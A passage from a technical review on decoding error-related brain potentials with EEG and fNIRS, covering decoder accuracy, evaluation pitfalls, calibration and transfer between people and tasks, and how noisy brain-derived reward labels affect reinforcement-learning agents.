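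Riemannian methods represent each response by its covariance matrix. This matrix ignores the order of the voltages, so decoders for event-related potentials usually add the average response as extra channels, so that the matrix also reflects how well the new response matches the average. The methods compare matrices by ratios instead of differences. With a single channel, the distance between two variances v₁ and v₂ is |ln(v₂/v₁)|, which puts variances of 1 and 4 a distance of 1.39 apart. If better contact with the scalp doubles every voltage, the variances become 4 and 16 but the distance stays at 1.39, whereas the ordinary difference grows from 3 to 12. To classify the matrices, software takes the logarithm of each one relative to an average matrix, which gives a list of numbers that LDA can use.

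Neural networks learn the filters and the classifier together. EEGNet, a network for EEG, first slides short filters along each electrode's recording to pick out useful frequencies. It then learns a spatial filter for each frequency filter, combines the results over time and outputs a label. It has only about 2,000 parameters because calibration sessions are short and a larger network could overfit the data.

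Pretrained models first learn from other people's recordings. LaBraM, which has 5.8 million parameters, was trained on more than 2,500 hours of EEG from 16 datasets. Its developers first built a vocabulary of typical short stretches of EEG. They then hid parts of each recording and trained the model to predict which vocabulary entries belonged there. This training needs no labels, so researchers need labelled responses only to fit the model to a task.

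So far this extra training has not clearly helped with event-related potentials. *Benchmarking ERP Analysis* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared three pretrained models with ten networks trained from scratch and two sets of hand-designed measurements on 12 public datasets, testing on people who were not in the training data. The pretrained models had no clear advantage over the networks trained from scratch, and a network called EEGConformer had the best average rank. None of the tasks involved telling errors from correct actions. The closest was telling matching from conflicting rows in the flanker task, where both EEGConformer and a simple linear classifier using 91 hand-designed measurements reached 64 per cent accuracy.

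Another approach is to build knowledge of the response into the network. *The Deep-Match Framework for Event-Related Potential Detection in EEG* (2026) initializes a network's filters with a template of the expected response instead of standard values. The networks were tested on people left out of the training data, using the F1 score, which combines the share of real events found with the share of detections that are real. The highest score was 0.71 with the template and 0.59 for the standard network, but for most people the improvement was slight.

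### What decoders have achieved

An accuracy figure means little without the share of errors in the test data. If a robot is wrong in 20 per cent of its moves, a program that calls every move correct is 80 per cent accurate. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, EEGNet had an accuracy of 79 per cent on a task with common and rare sounds, higher than EEGConformer's 75, but its other scores were what a program would get by calling every sound common. Wang and colleagues trained all the networks with the same settings, which may not have suited EEGNet.

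Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, since such a program scores 50 per cent. The area under the curve (AUC) also avoids it. The AUC is the probability that the decoder scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct move, so random guessing gives 50 per cent.

The accuracies of 70 to 80 per cent that Chavarriaga and colleagues found typical came from small groups and varied tasks. In one study, five people moved a cursor by imagining movements, and the decoder recognised errors with about 80 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was higher, at 91 per cent, for seven people's own hasty key presses in a flanker task. Typing mistakes were much harder to detect. Nine people typed dictated numbers and made errors in at most 3.6 per cent of keystrokes, so the decoder had very few errors to learn from. It detected 69 per cent of the errors but also flagged 48 per cent of the correct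 keystrokes, giving a balanced accuracy of only about 60 per cent.

The choice of decoder seems to explain less of this variation than the recordings do. *Single trial detection of error-related potentials in brain-machine interfaces* (Yasemin, 2022) tested a range of decoders on 11 datasets, drawing on studies that had detected ErrPs live with a balanced accuracy of at least 75 per cent. The combinations of decoder and dataset scored between 58 and 73 per cent. LDA with shrinkage was the most reliable classifier, but accuracy depended strongly on the task and on how clearly the error responses stood out from the noise, so a better decoder can only partly make up for a weak response.

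Some robot experiments have reported much higher figures. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017), live detection reached an average balanced accuracy of 91 per cent with a simulated robot and 90 per cent with a real one, although individuals ranged from 73 to 99 per cent. The article puts the chance level at 58 to 60 per cent instead of 50 because a decoder that guesses can easily score that high by luck over so few trials.

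Decoding has been less accurate with more realistic scenes. In *Evaluating robotic actions*, Lingelbach, Rips and colleagues (2025) tested 16 people without surgical experience, who wore 64 electrodes and watched videos of a robot arm practising keyhole surgery on a dummy torso. The robot had to press a rod against a marked organ, firmly enough and in the right place. Each person silently judged 1,000 clips, each 1.5 seconds long, of which 35 per cent showed a poor action. The researchers fitted a separate decoder to each person, combining xDAWN, LDA and a Riemannian method.

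The decoder's best AUC was 67 per cent, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 62 per cent if its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. This result came from the period between 1,350 and 2,000 milliseconds after the clip began, while the two earlier periods gave AUCs of 60 and 58 per cent. The viewers had to check the position, length and pressure of each simulated cut, and they had nothing personally at stake. Lingelbach and colleagues suggest that both facts weakened the early error response. The later response could still train a robot between operations, but it would often come too late to stop the instrument.

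### When no marker shows the moment of the error

Most of these decoders rely on an event with a known time, such as a cursor jumping or a letter appearing. A robot in steady motion provides no such event. *Error-related potentials-based human-robot intelligent system* (Wang, 2022) gives the example of a robot that keeps driving forward when it should stop, an error the observer may notice at any point. Wang therefore made the robot signal its intentions before acting on them. On each run towards one of two targets, it signalled nine times on a screen it carried and once by turning. Each signal served as a time marker for the decoder, which classified the responses with 78 per cent accuracy.

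The alternative is asynchronous detection, in which the decoder repeatedly checks a moving window of the recording for an ErrP. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control*, had 15 people steer a robot arm towards a target with their right hand. In 30 per cent of trials the arm suddenly stopped following their hand, and people regained control when the decoder detected their response. The decoder had a true positive rate of 70 per cent and a true negative rate of 86.8 per cent, for a balanced accuracy of 78 per cent. *Feel Your Reach* describes an earlier experiment in the same project with a joystick and a cursor, also with a sudden loss of control in 30 per cent of trials. The decoder had no information about when these faults happened, but they were abrupt, so each response had a clear starting point.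 The timing of responses would vary more if a robot drifted gradually off course.

In 2022, Kim, Maurus and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) studied a longer action in *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction*. Nine people watched a simulated robot announce that it would point to a spanner, a screwdriver or a hammer. Its arm then moved for about five seconds before its fingers formed the pointing gesture. Some viewers could guess the choice from the movement, and others waited for the gesture. The decoder used 64 electrodes and 0.9-second windows, starting a new one every 0.05 seconds. Its balanced accuracy averaged 91 per cent and ranged from 80 to 97 per cent across individuals.

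This figure covers only windows that ended within a chosen two-second period, when the arm's direction had already made the choice clear. In ordinary use, a robot would need a decoder that runs continuously. At 20 decisions a second, a false-alarm rate of 9 per cent per window would produce 108 false positives in 1,200 decisions a minute. Many would come from overlapping windows and count as one alarm, but the rate would still have to be below 0.1 per cent to average no more than one false positive a minute. A designer could reduce false alarms by requiring several positive windows in a row, but this would slow detection and miss more errors. Kim, Maurus and colleagues do not report the number of false alarms per minute, which someone working beside the robot would notice most.

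The choice of electrodes also matters outside the laboratory. Conductive gel keeps the electrical resistance between electrode and scalp low, and both this group and Lingelbach's checked the resistance before recording. Dry electrodes are quicker to put on, but their contact is usually poorer and more sensitive to movement. Lingelbach and colleagues name a dry, mobile system as a next step. Their decoding accuracy was modest even with good contact, so a small drop from dry electrodes could leave little usable signal.

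### What a detection is worth

As an agent improves, a larger share of the errors a decoder detects are false, even if the decoder's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a decoder correctly classifies 80 per cent of errors and 80 per cent of correct moves. If the agent is wrong in half of 1,000 moves, the decoder detects 400 of the 500 errors and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 correct moves, so 80 per cent of its detections are real errors. If the agent is wrong in only 10 per cent of the moves, the decoder detects 80 of the 100 errors and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 correct moves, so only 80 of its 260 detections, or 31 per cent, are real errors.

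This also affects designs that use the decoder's probability instead of a yes-or-no label. If a decoder learned from equal numbers of errors and correct moves, a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 for an error. When only one move in ten is wrong, the odds before using the brain signal are 1 to 9, so the combined odds are 4 to 9 and the probability is 0.31. A reward of 1 − p, like the one Kim, Shin and Lee used, would then be 0.69 instead of 0.2. The correction is simple if the designer knows the agent's current error rate, but that rate keeps changing as the agent learns.

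Information theory gives a measure of how much each label tells the agent. When errors and correct moves are equally common and the decoder is equally accurate on both, a label carries

1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

and e is the decoder's error rate. A perfect label carries one bit and a coin toss carries none.

| Accuracy on both classes | Bits per label, half of moves wrong | Bits per label, 10% of moves wrong | Real errors among detections, 10% of moves wrong |
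|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.04 | 21% |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.10 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.21 | 50% |

Raising decoding accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent more than doubles the information in each label. If half the moves are wrong, an agent needs at least 3.6 labels at 80 per cent accuracy to learn as much as from one reliable button press, and more than eight at 70 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the decoder's mistakes are random and not concentrated on one kind of move. Decoding can still be worthwhile if the observer would be watching anyway and presses no buttons.

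### Why published figures can be too high

Sliding windows make it easy to test a decoder on data it was trained on. Two windows of 0.9 seconds that start 0.05 seconds apart share 94 per cent of their data. If a researcher assigns windows at random to training and testing, nearly every test window has a close copy in the training set, and the decoder can score well by matching the two. Keeping whole actions, or better still whole recordings, on one side of the split avoids this problem. Kim, Maurus and colleagues trained on seven whole recordings from each person and tested on another. That left only 18 wrong actions per person in the test, so misclassifying every window of one wrong action would lower that person's balanced accuracy by almost three percentage points.

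Choices made before the final test can also leak information from the test data. An xDAWN filter uses the labels, so researchers must fit it using only the training data. They must choose the time window the same way. Kim, Maurus and colleagues selected their windows after comparing many combinations across participants, and Lingelbach and colleagues took their three periods from an earlier analysis of the same recordings. Either choice may have raised the score a little if the test responses influenced the choice. To check for leaks, researchers can shuffle the labels between whole actions and repeat the entire procedure, including these choices. If the score stays above chance, information is leaking from the test data.

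Leaving out participants has a similar effect, because some people produce weak or unusual responses. Kim, Maurus and colleagues reported results for all nine participants, but their average would have risen from 91 to 93 per cent without the two lowest scorers. Readers can judge an average better when researchers set exclusion criteria in advance and publish every participant's score.

Even with a proper split, a decoder can exploit visual differences between errors and correct actions. In the surgical clips, small lights marked the target and went out when the robot pressed it correctly. After a failure, some or all stayed lit. A decoder could therefore score above chance by detecting the brain's response to a light going out, even if the viewer wasn't judging the robot. Lingelbach and colleagues acknowledge that the lights may have influenced the responses. They argue that the differences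 arose in late, evaluative stages of processing, but the lights also changed partway through the clip, so late timing alone doesn't exclude a visual explanation.

The DFKI experiment avoided this problem because the same gesture could be right or wrong. Pointing to the hammer was correct if the robot had announced the hammer and wrong if it had announced the spanner. As long as each tool is the right choice as often as the wrong one, a decoder can't infer the label from the picture alone. Experiments with cursors and robot arms can do the same by moving the target, so that a step to the left is correct in some trials and wrong in others.

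Moving the target also makes it harder for a decoder to rely on eye movements, because the direction of gaze no longer matches the label. But viewers may still look longer at a failure or blink later after it, whichever way the robot moved. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that several groups found little influence of eye movements on their decoders, but still advise checking in every study with moving objects. Lingelbach and colleagues used an automatic procedure to remove eye activity from their recordings, but the electrodes that contributed most to their decoder included one just above the right eye and two near the left temple, where traces of eye movement are likely to remain. They describe this left-right pattern as new and ask for replication. Their laboratory had an eye tracker, and a decoder trained on gaze data alone would show how far eye movements could account for the 67 per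 cent.

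## Calibration and transfer between people, tasks and days

Researchers usually fit an error decoder to one person and one task, which requires a calibration session of 20 to 30 minutes. *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2024) warns that participants may find these sessions monotonous and tiring.

Calibration sessions are long because errors have to be rare. In their 2022 review, Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues put the usual error rate during calibration at 20 to 30 per cent. If a decoder needs 100 examples of the error response and the error rate is 20 per cent, the person has to watch 500 moves, which takes about 42 minutes at 5 seconds a move. An error rate of 50 per cent would shorten the session to 17 minutes but weaken the response. At 5 per cent, the session would last 2 hours and 47 minutes. In one of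 the experiments that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues analysed in 2024, 13 people steered a snake in a video game by imagining movements, and the game failed to follow their commands 5 per cent of the time. This gave about 28 usable error responses per person, too few to fit a personal decoder.

Calibration takes less time when the task is faster. In *Handling few training data*, Kim and Kirchner (2016) had people watch a program move a cursor past obstacles to 20 targets, and recorded 99 wrong and 990 right moves in about two minutes. That is roughly nine moves a second, so the response to each error overlaps with the responses to the next few moves. Kim and Kirchner also point out that machines in real use seldom make mistakes, and that patients may not be well enough for a long recording. A designer therefore has to make the machine fail on purpose to record enough errors in a short session.

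### Why a decoder stops working

A decoder's weights apply to particular electrodes and delays. The folds of the cortex differ between people, so activity in the same region produces different patterns on the scalp. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues imitated this variation in simulated participants by moving the sources of the signal by up to 10 millimetres and varying their orientation by up to 20 per cent. A cap that sits slightly further forward than the day before also changes which activity each electrode picks up.

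The equipment may matter too. Seven people played the snake game with the keyboard, first wearing dry electrodes and then wet ones. The first positive peak came 216 milliseconds after the snake's wrong turn with the dry cap and 192 milliseconds after it with the wet one. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues could not tell whether the caps or the sessions caused the difference. The wet cap always came second, so practice or fatigue could have contributed. The researchers also excluded one person who had slept badly and felt extremely tired. This makes the comparison of decoders cleaner, but people who train household robots will sometimes be tired.

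In *Task-dependent signal variations in EEG error-related potentials for brain-computer interfaces*, Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez identify a difficulty specific to error signals, which is that assessing a device's actions becomes a new mental task whenever the device changes. Imagining hand movements, by contrast, is the same mental task whether the device is a spelling program or a wheelchair. The response may also depend on how obvious the error is, because the later positive peak grows as people become more aware of an error, according to *Error-related Potential Variability* (2023). A blatant mistake in a calibration game may therefore produce a different response from a robot's slightly clumsy grip.

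Classifiers seem to lose less performance on a new day than on a new person. *A deep neural network and transfer learning combined method for cross-task classification* tested one network on a public dataset of people watching a moving cursor. The network scored 78.7 per cent within a session, 77.0 per cent on a different session and 71.8 per cent on a person left out of the training data. The dataset has only six people, but the result is consistent with *Using frequency-domain features for the generalization of EEG error-related potentials*, which describes the timing of each user's responses as stable over time, though not between tasks.

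### From one task to another

Delay is the easiest of these differences to correct. Software can estimate the delay by comparing the average response from an old task with the average from a few trials of the new one, then shift the old recordings by that amount. If people respond 60 milliseconds later to a robot arm than to a cursor, the software moves every cursor recording 60 milliseconds later and uses it as a training example for the arm. *Latency correction of error-related potentials reduces BCI calibration time* (Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2014) used this kind of correction to shorten the training period for a new task by up to half without reducing live performance. That would save as much as 21 of the 42 minutes calculated above. The correction still requires some labelled data from the new task, and a single shift cannot fully align the responses if some peaks move further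 than others.

Another remedy is to use the signal's power at each frequency, which, unlike its voltage at each moment, does not change when the wave shifts in time. *Using frequency-domain features for the generalization of EEG error-related potentials* reports a stable low-frequency pattern across tasks. However, a decoder using only power discards the order of the peaks, which helps to distinguish an error response from other slow waves.

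Kim and Kirchner transferred decoders from watching to playing. Their eight participants played the cursor game with the arrow keys, while the computer misdirected 9 per cent of the moves, and also watched the program play. Two minutes of watching contained twice as many errors as two minutes of play, because players kept pausing to plan their route. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues report that a decoder trained on two minutes of watching detected errors during play with a balanced accuracy of 79 per cent. A decoder trained on other people's play reached 75 per cent. But for four of the eight people, the transferred decoder did worse than one fitted to their own play, which took eight minutes to record.

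The best time window for a decoder depends on whether it will be transferred to another task. Between 600 and 800 milliseconds after an error, watching produces a stronger negative wave than interacting. *Choice of training data for classifier transfer in error related potentials* found that including this period improved decoding when people watched in both calibration and use. A window ending at 600 milliseconds worked better for transfer from watching to interacting, because the two responses have similar shapes up to that point. Choosing the window that scores best on the calibration task may therefore make the transferred decoder worse.

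The live accuracies of about 90 per cent in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* also depended on this kind of transfer, because participants only watched the robot during calibration but directed it with gestures while the decoder ran.

### From one person to another

The most direct way to avoid personal calibration is to pool recordings from other people. Researchers test this by leaving one person out of the training data, measuring accuracy on that person, and repeating this for everyone in the group. Iturrate, Montesano and colleagues were the first to try it for error responses, in *Minimizing Calibration Time of Single-Trial Recognition of Error Potentials in Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues reviewed the later attempts, including one by Schönleitner and colleagues, and added their own. The first row of the table gives ordinary accuracy, and the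 other rows give balanced accuracy.

| Experiment | People | Personal decoder | Decoder trained on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iturrate and colleagues | 4 | 76% | 70% |
| Lopes-Dias and colleagues | 15 | 78% | 80% |
| Schönleitner and colleagues | 12 | 88% | 73% |
| Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, dry electrodes | 7 | 79% | 71% |
| Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, wet electrodes | 7 | 82% | 73% |

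The exception is the experiment by Lopes-Dias and colleagues, in which a robot arm stopped following its user's commands. The difference between the personal and pooled decoders was not statistically significant, but it varied from person to person. People whose responses were easy to decode did worse with the pooled decoder, while some people with hard-to-decode responses did better. A likely reason for the improvement is that weak responses give a poor estimate of the right weights, so data from many other people are more useful than a short personal recording.

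If errors and correct moves are equally common and equally easy to detect, a drop in accuracy from 82 to 73 per cent cuts the information in each label by more than half, from about 0.33 to 0.15 bits. The personal decoder in the wet-electrode experiment was calibrated on 1,200 moves, during which a pooled decoder could already have been providing labels. At these rates, the personal decoder would overtake the pooled one in total information after about 2,300 moves, including calibration. A pooled decoder is therefore better for a short training run, and a personal one is better for an observer who will work with the same robot for weeks.

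*ERP-XTTN* (Wyman and Hirshfield, 2026) narrowed the gap between general and personal decoders on one dataset. Its decoder compares the peaks in each response with template peaks taken from other people's averages. Using three electrodes and no data from the person being tested, it reached a balanced accuracy of 76.6 per cent on recordings from which Schönleitner and colleagues had obtained 72.7 per cent with 27 electrodes. The decoder could run live because its filter needs no future samples. The personal decoders of Schönleitner and colleagues still did far better, at 88.3 per cent.

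Wyman and Hirshfield noticed that when their decoder wrongly flagged correct moves as errors, the brain responses to those moves resembled responses to real errors. Viewers may sometimes have perceived errors that the experimenter had not planned, but the resemblance is weak evidence of this, because a decoder that selects responses by their shape will also select random noise that happens to have that shape.

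A decoder can be trained on simulated participants, without recording anyone. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues simulated 15 participants with 1,200 responses each, varying the size, width and timing of every peak. A decoder trained only on these simulations reached 71.0 per cent on the wet-electrode recordings, nearly as good as one trained on real people. On the dry-electrode recordings it reached 62.7 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for the decoder trained on real people. It recognised errors about as well as that decoder but mislabelled more correct moves. Few publications describe the response to a correct move in enough detail to simulate it well.

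Alignment tries to make people's recordings comparable before pooling them. For decoders that use covariance matrices, the software computes each person's average matrix M and replaces every matrix C with

C′ = M^(−1/2) C M^(−1/2)

With a single electrode, this means dividing each variance by the person's average variance. If one person's variances average 4 and another's average 16, then a variance of 8 in the first person and one of 32 in the second both become 2. This step needs only unlabeled recordings of the new person, but it does not correct a difference in delay.

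Most of the evidence that covariance methods help with transfer comes from signals other than error responses. Khazem, Chevallier and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing subject-dependent calibration for BCI with Riemannian transfer learning*, used covariance matrices to train classifiers on data from several people, which in most cases made them significantly more reliable. They tested P300 responses, imagined movement and responses to flickering lights. In the comparison by Wyman and Hirshfield, a decoder using covariance matrices had an AUC of 78.5 per cent for new people watching the moving cursor, compared with 79.2 per cent for the neural network EEGNet.

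### Adding a little personal data

A decoder trained on other people can also be the starting point for a new person's decoder. Schönleitner and colleagues updated theirs with labelled responses from the new person, which raised its balanced accuracy from 72.7 to 84.3 per cent, close to the 88.3 per cent of a fully personal decoder. Labels are available during calibration because the experimenter knows which moves are wrong, but they are harder to get in ordinary use, when the brain signal is supposed to supply that information. Occasional button presses could provide some labels.

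When the decoder instead updated itself with its own labels, accuracy fell to 68.5 per cent. If a decoder is 72.7 per cent accurate on both correct and wrong moves, and 20 per cent of moves are wrong, about 60 per cent of the responses it labels as errors follow correct moves. Training on these labels reinforces the decoder's mistakes. Schönleitner and colleagues found that self-updating could help people for whom the decoder already worked better than average.

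Fine-tuning applies the same idea to neural networks. *A deep neural network and transfer learning combined method for cross-task classification* first trained a network on two datasets of error responses, one recorded with a spelling program and one with a task called Gaze Scaler. It then continued the training on the moving-cursor data and reached accuracies of 72 to 79 per cent, significantly higher than those of existing methods on that dataset. The first stage used error responses from other tasks, whereas large pretrained models train on general EEG, which gave no clear advantage in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

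### Blood flow and the NEURO-LOOP dataset

Transfer has been even harder with fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen through the forehead. The main evidence is a dataset from the NEURO-LOOP project, which Santaniello and colleagues presented in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in March 2026. They recorded 25 people aged 19 to 27 with three simulated agents: a robot arm that had to place a cube on a marked spot, a spacecraft landing between flags (Lunar Lander), and a bird flying through gaps between pipes (Flappy Bird). Participants either watched an agent or controlled it themselves with a keyboard or game controller, which made six conditions. Each person did three or four conditions, for two to five minutes each, and every condition had at least ten participants.

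In the watching conditions, the agent began with a near-optimal policy but could switch to poor actions, after which it kept failing until the end of the episode. Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) set the probability of this switch at about 0.3 in *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, an earlier paper from the project. A suboptimal robot arm moved smoothly to the wrong place, while a worst-case arm moved jerkily or threw the cube. The decoder had to classify behaviour either as good or bad, or as optimal, suboptimal or worst-case.

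The labels came from the agents' actions, not the participants' opinions. Every moment of an episode after the failure counted as bad, whether or not the viewer had noticed. Santaniello and colleagues also computed a continuous label by comparing each action with those of ten near-optimal policies and averaging the differences. They used several policies because a task may have more than one good solution, but averaging does not fully account for this. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, and five policies move left (−1) while five move right (+1). A robot that moves right differs from them by (0 + 2)/2 = 1 on average. A robot that stands still also differs by 1, although a viewer would hardly judge the two alike. Using the smallest difference instead of the average would give 0 for the first robot and 1 for the second.

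Santaniello and colleagues report an average F1 score of 67 per cent for two classes and 46 per cent for three, where chance is 50 and 33. These scores come from decoders trained and tested on different data from the same group of people. The table also gives scores for a person left out of the training data, before and after fine-tuning on about 20 per cent of that person's data. The last row averages the six conditions.

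| Condition | Two classes, same people | Two classes, new person | Two classes, fine-tuned | Three classes, same people | Three classes, new person | Three classes, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, watching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Robot, controlling | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Lunar Lander, watching | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
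| Lunar Lander, controlling | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Flappy Bird, watching | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Flappy Bird, controlling | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

On average, the decoders did no better than chance on a new person. Santaniello and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised scores by 17 per cent for two classes and 41 per cent for three, but these are relative gains from a very low starting point. In the table, the average two-class score rises from 0.49 to 0.55, a gain of 13 per cent that leaves the decoder only slightly above chance.

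Two-class scores were about the same whether participants watched or were in control. This is encouraging because an agent that learns from an observer has to act for itself. With three classes, the difference between watching and controlling depended on the domain. For Flappy Bird, the score was 0.51 for controlling and 0.35 for watching. Participants described watching the spacecraft and the bird as "boring", and inattention may have weakened their responses.

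Santaniello and colleagues also trained models to predict the continuous label. For people whose data was in the training set, the models explained about 77 per cent of the variation when participants watched the agent and 81 per cent when they controlled it. For new people in the controlled Lunar Lander condition, they explained 1 per cent, which rose to 23 per cent after fine-tuning on 30 per cent of the person's data. Strong individual differences could cause this drop, as could any overlap between training and test windows, since six-second windows that start a second apart share 83 per cent of their recording. Testing the same people in a later session would help to separate these explanations.

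### Set-up time in button presses

In the 42 minutes it takes to record 100 error responses, the person could instead judge each of the 500 moves by pressing a button, and the agent could learn from these judgments immediately. The agent learns nothing from a calibration session, in which the experimenter has planned the errors.

If the person never presses the wrong button and half the agent's moves are wrong, about 3.6 labels decoded at 80 per cent accuracy carry as much information as one press. After calibration, the observer would have to watch another 1,800 moves, which would take two and a half hours, to give the agent as much information as the 500 presses did. Someone willing to judge every move with a button would therefore always give the agent more information than the decoder could. If the person grew tired after 500 presses and then judged only one move in ten, the decoder would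 match the button's total after about 2,800 further moves, or nearly four hours.

Shorter calibration changes this comparison considerably. In the two minutes of watching that Kim and Kirchner used, a person could press a button only 24 times at the same pace, and a pooled decoder needs no calibration from a new user. People who cannot press a button do not have that alternative. *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials in participants with a spinal cord injury using a generic classifier*, a 2020 article, applied a pooled decoder to a group for whom long calibration may be a particular burden.

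## Learning algorithms for unreliable reward labels

Decoders misread many responses, so an agent that learns from their output often receives a reward with the wrong sign. The harm depends on whether the errors are random and on how the agent uses the labels.

### What random mistakes do to the reward

Let f be the decoder's false-alarm rate and m its miss rate, and let the reward be −1 when it detects an error and +1 when it does not. A correct action earns +1 with probability 1 − f and −1 with probability f, which averages 1 − 2f. A wrong action earns −1 with probability 1 − m and +1 with probability m, which averages 2m − 1. The difference between the two averages is

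(1 − 2f) − (2m − 1) = 2(1 − f − m)

A perfect decoder would give a difference of 2 between the average rewards for correct and wrong actions. With a false-alarm rate f = 0.2 and a miss rate m = 0.3, correct actions average 0.6 and wrong ones −0.4, which halves the difference. Correct actions still earn more on average whenever f + m is below 1. If f + m equals 1, the labels carry no information, as when a program flags 70 per cent of all moves at random (f = 0.7, m = 0.3). If f + m is above 1, wrong actions earn more on average and the agent learns to make mistakes.

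Statisticians call the quantity 1 − f − m Youden's index, or J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that J also determines the direction of learning in group relative policy optimization, a method for training language models. The method grades several answers to the same question and divides the grades by their standard deviation. The average difference between the scaled grades of good and bad answers is then J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy grades. If f = 0.2 and m = 0.3 and half the answers are bad, noise reduces this difference from 2.0 to 1.0. If only one answer in ten is bad, the difference falls from 3.3 to 1.2, so the same noise removes a larger share of it once the model gives mostly good answers.

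### Mistakes that favour particular moves

The derivation assumes that the false-alarm rate f and the miss rate m are the same for every move. If they vary, a correct move has a higher average reward than a wrong one only if the correct move's false-alarm rate and the wrong move's miss rate add up to less than 1. Suppose the correct move is a fast swing that startles the observer, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5, and the wrong move is a slow drift that the observer usually overlooks, with a miss rate of 0.6. The average reward is 0 for the swing and +0.2 for the drift, so the agent learns to drift. This can happen even if the decoder's overall accuracy is fairly high, and extra labels make the agent more certain of the wrong choice.

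Some evidence suggests that miss rates vary in this way. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) recorded EEG from people watching a program navigate a maze. The decoder detected 77 per cent of the errors in which the program moved to a wrong square and 72 per cent of those in which it stayed still. If each detected error gave a reward of −1 and each missed error +1, the average reward would be −0.54 for a wrong move and −0.44 for staying still, which would slightly bias an agent towards staying still.

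Accuracy also varied more between different wrong moves (standard deviation 28 percentage points) than between different correct ones (14 points). Xu and colleagues conclude that some errors provoke a clearer response than others. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because a move that a person saw only two or three times can easily score 0 or 100 per cent. The labels' error rates can also change during training, since observers may respond differently once wrong moves become rare.

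Timing errors can also assign labels to the wrong move. If a fraction q of the labels belongs to the previous move, and one move's correctness is unrelated to the next, the difference in average reward between correct and incorrect moves shrinks by a fraction q. However, a robot often corrects an error on its next move. If every label arrives one move late, the robot receives the penalty for stepping away from the target when it steps back toward it.

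### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

The average noisy reward can also be written in terms of the true reward r, which is +1 or −1:

average reward = (1 − f − m)r + (m − f)

With f = 0.2 and m = 0.3 this is 0.5r + 0.1, so the noise halves the reward and adds a constant of 0.1 to every move. If all episodes have the same number of moves, the constant makes no difference, because it adds up to the same total whatever the agent does. But if reaching the target ends the episode, the agent can collect more of the constant by taking longer.

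With a discount factor γ of 0.95, an agent one step from the target earns 0.6 by finishing immediately. Stepping away, stepping back and then finishing earns −0.4 + 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.95² × 0.6 = 0.71. The detour earns more each time the agent faces this choice, so the agent never finishes. With perfect labels, the detour would earn 0.85 and finishing immediately would earn 1. At these error rates, the problem appears once γ exceeds about 0.88, far above the 0.4 that Iturrate and colleagues used with their robot arm.

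Making every reward zero or negative has the opposite effect. If a detection gives a reward of −1 and anything else gives 0, a correct move earns −0.2 on average and a wrong one −0.7. Ten correct moves to the target then earn a total of −2, whereas crashing at once earns −0.7. The agent would learn to crash unless the designer added a large reward for success or a large penalty for crashing.

Rewards based on the decoder's estimated probability of an error, p, can also favour episodes of the wrong length. Kim, Shin and Lee, for example, used a reward of 1 − p. Suppose p averages 0.3 after correct moves and 0.7 after wrong ones. Without discounting, an agent that reaches its target in 10 correct moves then earns an average total of 7, while one that wanders for 40 moves, half of them wrong, earns 20.

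| Reward | Correct move | Wrong move | 10 correct moves | 40 moves, half wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 20 |
| 0.5 − p | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2 | 0 |

The rewards for correct and wrong moves differ by 0.4 in both rows, but only 0.5 − p favours the direct route. Subtracting p from 0.5 works only if the decoder's averages for correct and wrong moves are equally far from 0.5, on opposite sides. If they fell to 0.2 and 0.6, the direct route would earn 3 and the wandering one 4, and the designer would have to subtract p from 0.4 instead. Kim, Shin and Lee also add task rewards for success, which can outweigh the benefit of wandering if they are large enough.

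### How many labels an agent needs

An agent can overcome random labelling errors by collecting several labels for the same move and taking the majority. If a decoder is equally accurate on correct and wrong moves, the number of independent labels needed for the majority to be right 95 per cent of the time depends on the decoder's accuracy as follows.

| Accuracy | J | Labels for a 95% reliable majority | 1/J² |
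|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1 | about 270 | 100 |
| 60% | 0.2 | about 65 | 25 |
| 70% | 0.4 | about 15 | 6.3 |
| 80% | 0.6 | about 7 | 2.8 |

The last column comes from a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018). The theorem covers a form of Q-learning that first corrects each reward for known error rates. With two possible rewards, the number of samples this algorithm needs grows at most in proportion to 1/J². Near chance level, a small loss of accuracy therefore raises this upper bound sharply.

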